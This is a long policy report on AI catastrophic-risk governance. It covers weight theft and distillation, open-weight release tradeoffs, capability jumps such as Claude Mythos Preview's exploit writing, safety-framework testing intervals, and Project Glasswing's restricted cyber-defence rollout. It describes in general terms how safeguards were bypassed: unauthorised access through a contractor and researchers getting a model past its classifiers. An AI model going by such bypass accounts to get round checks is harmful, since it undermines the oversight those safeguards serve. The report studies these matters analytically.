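Limits on outgoing network traffic protect smaller models less well. GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that Anthropic tested, has 320 billion weights. If a company kept a model of that size secret and stored each weight in one byte, a thief could copy it in about nine hours at 10 megabytes a second. Thieves could also compress the weights before sending them, with some loss of quality. A popular chatbot may send out terabytes of answers, so the company has to limit each secure system separately as well as monitor the total. Limiting network traffic also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

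No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a company might not notice one or might prefer not to announce it. Once weights leak, a developer can do little about it. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to LLaMA, a family of language models. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public forum, and Meta could not retrieve the copies.

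Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best answers from Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, according to Lawfare. Limits on outbound data don't prevent distillation, because the rival receives the answers as an ordinary customer. Distillation is slower and less exact than theft, and the developer can at least look for it and close the accounts involved.

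### What people lose when weights stay closed

Withholding weights also gives up benefits that are hard to recover. AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw it. They can rely on it in this way only because release is irreversible. Some kinds of safety research also require access to the weights.

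Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial appeal, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants on phones with no signal. A company that withholds a model can release it later, but that won't bring back a crop that a farmer lost in the meantime.

These benefits are real but come mostly from small or specialised models, so a developer could withhold its most capable general model without affecting the cassava farmers. The harder cases are those where the benefit depends on the same skill that makes a model dangerous. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a newsletter column, describes how OpenAI accidentally launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it turned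 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The columnist's team had a similar problem when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan the team's software for weaknesses.

GLM-5.2 was also the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it that summer. Its release helped a defender who could not get help elsewhere, but it gave every attacker the same tool. A closed developer could meet some of this need by giving vetted defenders looser settings, but defenders would have to apply for access, and the developer could refuse.

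Companies that sell access to closed models have a commercial interest in this argument. Lawfare repeats a claim by a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies regularly lobby for a ban on open-weight models. That interest is a reason to trust tests by AISI and other government bodies more than a company's account of its competitor, but it doesn't change the fact that nobody can recall a released model.

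### Compared with what?

OpenAI and Moonshot defended their releases by pointing to marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do. If anyone can download an equally capable model, publishing another adds little risk. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Maier adds that Moonshot considered K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

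This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but small increases can add up because each release can raise the baseline for the next. If each new open-weight model scored four points higher than the best one before it on some test of dangerous ability, ten releases would add 40 points without anyone having decided that a 40-point increase was acceptable. A developer can avoid this by also setting a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it checked gpt-oss against its High threshold.

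Estimates of the risk added by an open release also depend on which model it is compared with. Attackers can't use the full ability of a closed model with working classifiers, so publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model may still give them something new. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, assuming that attackers could get around o3's safeguards. That assumption was plausible in 2025, but it becomes less so as safeguards on closed models improve, and an open release then adds more risk than a comparison of raw ability would suggest.

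Moonshot's comparison with closed models is therefore less relevant than its comparison with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which people could also download. On Moonshot's in-house test, the released K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model, while the version trained with the hacking material would have scored above it. By this measure, the filtering kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the best freely available model for this kind of attack, although it was still close behind DeepSeek's.

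### How much time restraint buys

If one company withholds its weights, a rival may soon publish the weights of an equally good model. Withholding then delays the danger without preventing it, and the value of withholding depends on how long the delay lasts. Researchers estimate the delay by finding the best open-weight model and checking when a closed model first performed as well.

In the summer of 2026, AISI measured how far the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed closed models at hacking. On short tasks, it matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model from just under seven months earlier. Barry makes a similar estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Epoch AI calculated in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four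 months since January. The latest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compared scores on a general index on 3 December.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
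| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 177 days |

The gap between open-weight models and the leading models changes constantly. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and grew to 93 over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka counts only from public releases, so open-weight models are further behind the models that leading companies have not released. Some of the apparent catching up may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for.

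AISI estimates that open-weight models are now less far behind in hacking than the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and kept from general release. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, so this evidence does not establish how far behind open-weight models are in biology.

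Three to seven months is less time than Anthropic needed to develop its first classifiers for Opus 4. It may still be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws a new model can find, if they hear about them. It is less clear what anyone could do about a biological threat in that time, because new vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer.

The gap also depends partly on what developers and governments decide. If every company releases its weights because it predicts that a rival soon will, the prediction becomes self-fulfilling. But Moonshot has limited what it will publish, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software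 flaws. AsiaOne describes the controls as a draft, and they may not cover open-weight models. Still, a company deciding whether to withhold its weights should not treat a rival's release as certain.

A developer can keep some control for longer by hosting a model before publishing its weights, because publication cannot be reversed. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent its two-week delay testing the model with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough to find obvious faults, but not to observe the biological misuse that worries OpenAI, which the company expects to take weeks or months of questions.

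## How suddenly do dangerous capabilities appear?

Developers argue that a model may gain a dangerous ability between one release and the next, so safeguards fitted to the last model may not suit the new one. In 2025, Anthropic acted on this worry by preparing stronger safeguards for the model that would follow Claude Sonnet 3.7. There is now good evidence of a sudden gain in hacking ability. General ability has grown quickly but more steadily, and there is little evidence on biology.

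### Three meanings of "jump"

People use "jump" for three different patterns. One is a discontinuity, in which a model gains far more ability from an increase in computing power than earlier models did. A developer that forecasts ability from computing power will underestimate that model.

A dangerous capability can also grow smoothly but quickly in calendar time. A developer can forecast this growth correctly and still run out of time to build a safeguard.

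The last is a threshold crossing, in which ability rises smoothly until it becomes useful for something new. This often happens with long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every step right, and each new model halves the rate at which it fails a step:

| Model | Fails a given step | Completes all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.004% |
| Second | 20% | 1.2% |
| Third | 10% | 12% |
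| Fourth | 5% | 36% |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 60% |

The models improve at a constant rate, but someone who tested only the whole task would see two nearly useless models, and then the success rate would rise from about 1% to 36% in two releases. Testing the individual steps would have given much more warning.

In real tasks, a model that can check its work and try again will improve more gradually than this, while a single very hard step can make every model fail until one can do it. In the Active Site laboratory trial, AI seemed to help novices with individual steps but not with the whole sequence, which may be the early part of such a curve. The manual work may also remain an obstacle however good the models' advice becomes.

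### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before safety frameworks existed, researchers had already argued about whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, which meant that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

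A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. A test that accepts only a completely correct sum works like the 20-step task. When they measured how close each answer was to the right one, the models' arithmetic improved smoothly.

Later work partly revived the original claim that some capabilities appear suddenly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

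Whether a jump in capability comes from all-or-nothing scoring matters little for safeguards, because an attacker also needs the whole task to work. Schaeffer and his co-authors did give developers some hope of forecasting such a jump with a finer-grained measure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest jump in a dangerous ability came in spring 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at finding security flaws. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks. But an attacker also needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

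Anthropic turned this exercise into a benchmark for its next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced only about two months after Opus 4.6. In 250 attempts, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits. In another 29, it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards an exploit.

These figures exaggerate the practical danger somewhat. The test left out the sandbox and other defences that protect a real browser, and Mozilla had already fixed all the flaws. Almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits were not 181 different attacks. Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.6 less systematically. Even so, these limitations can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 72%.

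Some of the change was probably a threshold crossing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack. They call this a "step-change" and cite it as a main reason for restricting the model's release.

Compounding explains only part of the jump, because the underlying skill also seems to have improved a great deal. If an exploit took 20 equally hard steps, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in 400 attempts, it would have failed about 23% of the steps, compared with about 1.6% for Mythos Preview. The failure rate would then have halved nearly four times in one release, where the example above assumed it halved once. The assumption that all steps are equally hard is crude, however.

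It is unclear whether Mythos Preview gained more ability than its computing power would predict. It cost about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, which suggests that it was a much larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates that Anthropic's progress in general ability was also unusually quick, as the title describes. But a much larger model uses much more computing power, so this is not clear evidence of a discontinuity.

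Anthropic had some warning. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on one hacking benchmark and in four months on another. These trends showed that Claude's hacking skills were improving quickly, but not that the next model would succeed at writing exploits most of the time. That month, Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

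### How fast ability grows

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon and uses it to track progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

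Growth this fast can outpace safeguards even without a sudden jump in capabilities. At that rate, the time horizon more than doubles between two models released four months apart. It grows more than fivefold in nine months, roughly the time Anthropic took to turn its first classifiers into a product.

Even a steady trend is hard to use for planning. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's tests contained few tasks that long. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, although METR measured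 it on different tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

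A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in ability, while a rise from 30 minutes to five hours requires much more. Someone who looked only at the time horizon might mistake the first increase for a jump in ability.

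METR's trend is also less informative about work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

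Models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result immediately, because companies can use those checks to train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Hacking is closer to this kind of task than making a biological weapon, which depends more on judgement and on experiments that take days or weeks. The jump in exploit writing is therefore a reason to expect more jumps in hacking, but only weak evidence that one is coming in biology.

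### Has progress sped up?

A trend can also become steeper, which makes forecasts based on the old rate too low. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies also train these models with much more reinforcement learning. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

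However, Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, which was based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions, so progress may have accelerated mainly where they concentrated their training.

Anthropic seems to have sped up more recently. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot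 check this properly.

Another possible explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic simply benefited later than OpenAI from the same training method. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's pace roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025. The cause matters for safeguards because a new method could raise the pace just once, whereas AI that helps build better AI could keep raising it.

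OpenAI's data on pretraining loss seem to show an even sharper change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

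This sudden change in loss is not necessarily a discontinuity, because Cotra and Denain plotted loss against release dates instead of computing power. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The earlier figures fit this account, since Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The same post reports a suspicion that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the shape of the graph, although its author doubts this.

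Broad measures of ability show no matching break in 2026. In early December, METR suggested that models also differ in how well they use long answers, an ability that can raise test scores while the loss barely moves. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits a comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

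Most of OpenAI's progress before 2026 did not show up in the loss, and general scores did not reveal the recent change in pretraining, which might lead to new abilities later. A developer could not have used either measure to predict when a model would start writing exploits.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind defers speculative risks because it does not expect large jumps in general ability without matching jumps in inputs, an assumption that Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity". If this assumption holds, the company needs to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and it can test its methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next.

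Continuity is mostly compatible with the claim that a dangerous ability can appear between two releases, because it rules out large discontinuities but not fast growth. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that they assume no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time. They think AI could automate research and start a runaway acceleration, leaving "very little calendar time in which to notice and react".

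Their assumption is also about general ability. A model can improve gradually across hundreds of tasks and still cross a threshold in one of them, as Mythos Preview probably did with exploits. Companies also choose how far apart to release their models. If one model uses ten times the computing power of the last, customers may see a jump, while the developer could have seen a smooth rise by testing versions in between.

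Google DeepMind cites continuous progress to justify waiting. Less capable models do give a developer warning when progress is gradual, but some safeguards take a fixed number of years to build. Suppose a dangerous ability is four model generations away. The developer has four years to prepare if generations are a year apart, but only one year if they are three months apart, even though ability rises by the same amount each generation. One year is enough to build a classifier but far too little to reach the highest level of security against state-backed thieves.

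Shah and colleagues address this partly by preferring safety measures that the company can apply quickly to its existing systems, and by suggesting that AI could take over more of the safety work. This is reasonable for research on training and monitoring, but it helps less with secure buildings and specialised chips. Google DeepMind can therefore put off work on a speculative risk more safely when the protection against it is quick to build, which continuous progress in AI capabilities does not by itself guarantee.

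### Testing intervals, margins and early warnings

In the first safety frameworks, developers prepared for sudden jumps in capability by combining regular tests with a safety margin. Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to run new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from further training and better tools. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous.

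The margin was larger than the interval between tests so that a model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning would have a successor tested before the danger arrived. The next tests would come before that successor had more than four times the computing power, and reaching the danger would take six times. OpenAI's first framework, from the same year, called for tests at every doubling of computing power. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training, with early-warning tests to cover the gap.

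Such a margin can cope with fast growth, and with a threshold crossing if the warning test measures the right steps. But it works only if ability rises predictably with computing power. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were making the same assumption in their laws just as companies were turning to reasoning models. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows why that assumption was a problem.

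Later frameworks rely less on fixed multiples. Anthropic extended its three-month interval to six months in 2024, and in February 2026 promised risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI's 2025 framework dropped the rule about doublings and focuses on testing new systems before release. Google DeepMind's 2025 version calls for regular tests without specifying how often, but keeps its alert threshold as an early warning.

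The newer rules suit a period when a model's ability depends on much more than the size of its training run, but they are harder for outsiders to check because companies have not specified how often they will test. How far below the dangerous level a warning should be set depends on the pace of progress. At METR's estimated rate, the time horizon more than triples in six months, so a warning set at half the dangerous level would come too late for a company that tested twice a year. Companies usually test major models before release, so the interval matters most for models that only their own staff use.

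A safety margin also requires a test that detects progress early. Counting only finished exploits would have given Opus 4.6 a score near zero, leaving little to extrapolate from. Scoring each part of an attack, such as gaining control of the registers, might have shown how close the next model was to finishing one. In biology, testing each step separately could likewise detect progress before any novice completes the whole sequence.

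Anthropic's July 2026 policy includes a threshold for the speed of progress. A model reaches it if overall progress is twice as fast as the quickest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

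Pachocki has proposed another kind of early warning, in which companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss alone. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and could use the time to find better training methods. When it resumed pretraining, those methods might produce the kind of jump the limit was meant to prevent.

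## What happened when a model was held back for cyber defenders?

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. This is the best available test of acting early, because people had already misused AI for hacking and outsiders can count some of the flaws that defenders fix. Defenders got about a five-month lead over anyone relying on open-weight models. But they found flaws much faster than they fixed them, and the clearest successes came when companies repaired their own software.

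### The decision

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme of that name on 7 April. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software code that automated tools had tested five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

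Outsiders could check some of this. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found what appeared to be the OpenBSD fix, dated 25 March, in code about 27 years old. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create buzz, but thought the caution was warranted this time. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said that AI-written reports of flaws used to be obvious rubbish but had recently begun to identify real problems.

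Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Withholding one model could not prevent that, but it could give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic also had much better evidence of danger than it had for Claude Opus 4, because Mythos Preview had written working exploits, which Opus 4.6 had almost never managed. It was therefore acting on a danger it had demonstrated, although it knew of no attack that had used the model.

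Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners access to the model, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and a public report within 90 days. It published a first report after 45 days.

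Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before releasing any similarly capable model to the public, it wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine those safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

### Unauthorised access on the first day

A small group that collects information about unreleased AI models gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they used a contractor's systems, apparently with help from someone who worked for a contractor. Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), the group had by then used the model regularly and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before CISA,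 the American government's cyber defence agency.

Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. The group had used a hosted model and had not copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. Even so, for two weeks the absence of attacks depended on the group choosing not to carry them out. Limiting a model to approved users offers little protection if any of their suppliers can let someone else in.

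### From restricted to general release

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeats a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release.

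A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described its safeguards as "now robust enough". The restriction had lasted nine weeks. Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months, but did not explain in its announcement what changed in the final week.

The company had some evidence for its confidence. Paid outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, and the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on hacking tests when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. However, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

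When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. Its head of product for research, Dianne Penn, told Fortune that the company wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could and would improve the safeguards after launch. Approved defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

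On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating an attack, and every other model Anthropic tested could write such code too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests.

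Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved their access on 26 June. Even these defenders had been without it for about two weeks. By Anthropic's account, a bypass that gave attackers nothing new had interrupted the defensive work the arrangement was meant to protect.

### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI had begun vetting security workers two months before Project Glasswing. Its programme, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), left the main model on general sale and relaxed its safeguards for approved users. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for code that demonstrates a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses by default, but for an approved defender it writes the code for use in a test environment. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, will run the test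 against a live system. OpenAI trained that version to refuse less often, not to be much better at hacking.

By October, Anthropic had a similar system, which The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes:

| User | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Approved defenders | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
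| Approved testers who attack systems with permission | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | Red Team Access |
| A few organisations authorised to test safety systems | No separate level | Specialized Access, with the fewest safeguards |

Anthropic tested these levels on 50 hacking tasks using Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked every task for an ordinary user and 46 for an approved defender. They blocked none for a user with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level, the company relies almost entirely on choosing the right customers and watching what they do. Stolen accounts are therefore a serious risk, which is why OpenAI requires approved users of its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins.

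OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6 Astra after safety tests showed that the model had critical hacking abilities, and offered approved defenders a permissive version of its existing model in the meantime. OpenAI released Astra in September with stricter isolation and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that the public version would review code for security but not create exploits.

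### How long the lead lasted

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. At least two companies had them sooner. OpenAI found Astra's critical abilities about four months after the April announcement. By September, Anthropic's researchers had concluded that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind.

GLM-5.3 matters more for measuring defenders' lead, because attackers could download it and easily get past its safeguards. Defenders therefore had a lead of about five months, plus the few weeks when some partners used Mythos Preview before the announcement. This estimate leaves out anyone with a comparable private model, such as a state intelligence agency. In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model that can exploit many recent flaws.

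In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that there was ever much of a lead. He called the project "a fantastic PR move" and wrote that Mythos was not better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of flaws. But Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the model. The AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. The lead was probably small for finding simple flaws and much larger for turning flaws into attacks.

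### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The lead was useful only if defenders used it to repair their software. Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. By October, the reported total was at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, found between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. It has not published a matching count of the flaws partners fixed.

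The records are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

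Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, has followed Anthropic's public records since April. His latest count is in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). On 2 November, Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Since early September, it had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

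| Record | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, own software, Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Anthropic, serious open-source flaws reported by 22 May | 530 | 75 |
| VulnCheck, Anthropic's open-source ledger, 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the number of fixes the whole project had produced. That is too low, since Mozilla alone fixed more. Anthropic's ledger of fixes leaves out repairs that partners made to their own code, and the company rarely updates it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the ledger listed 202 fixes in September while another Anthropic web page gave 421. Maintainers also can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, and at that time Anthropic had reported fewer than a tenth of its findings.

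But even a figure several times larger would be a small share of the total. Anthropic says that people must confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair, and that serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can move faster when they own the code. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own software.

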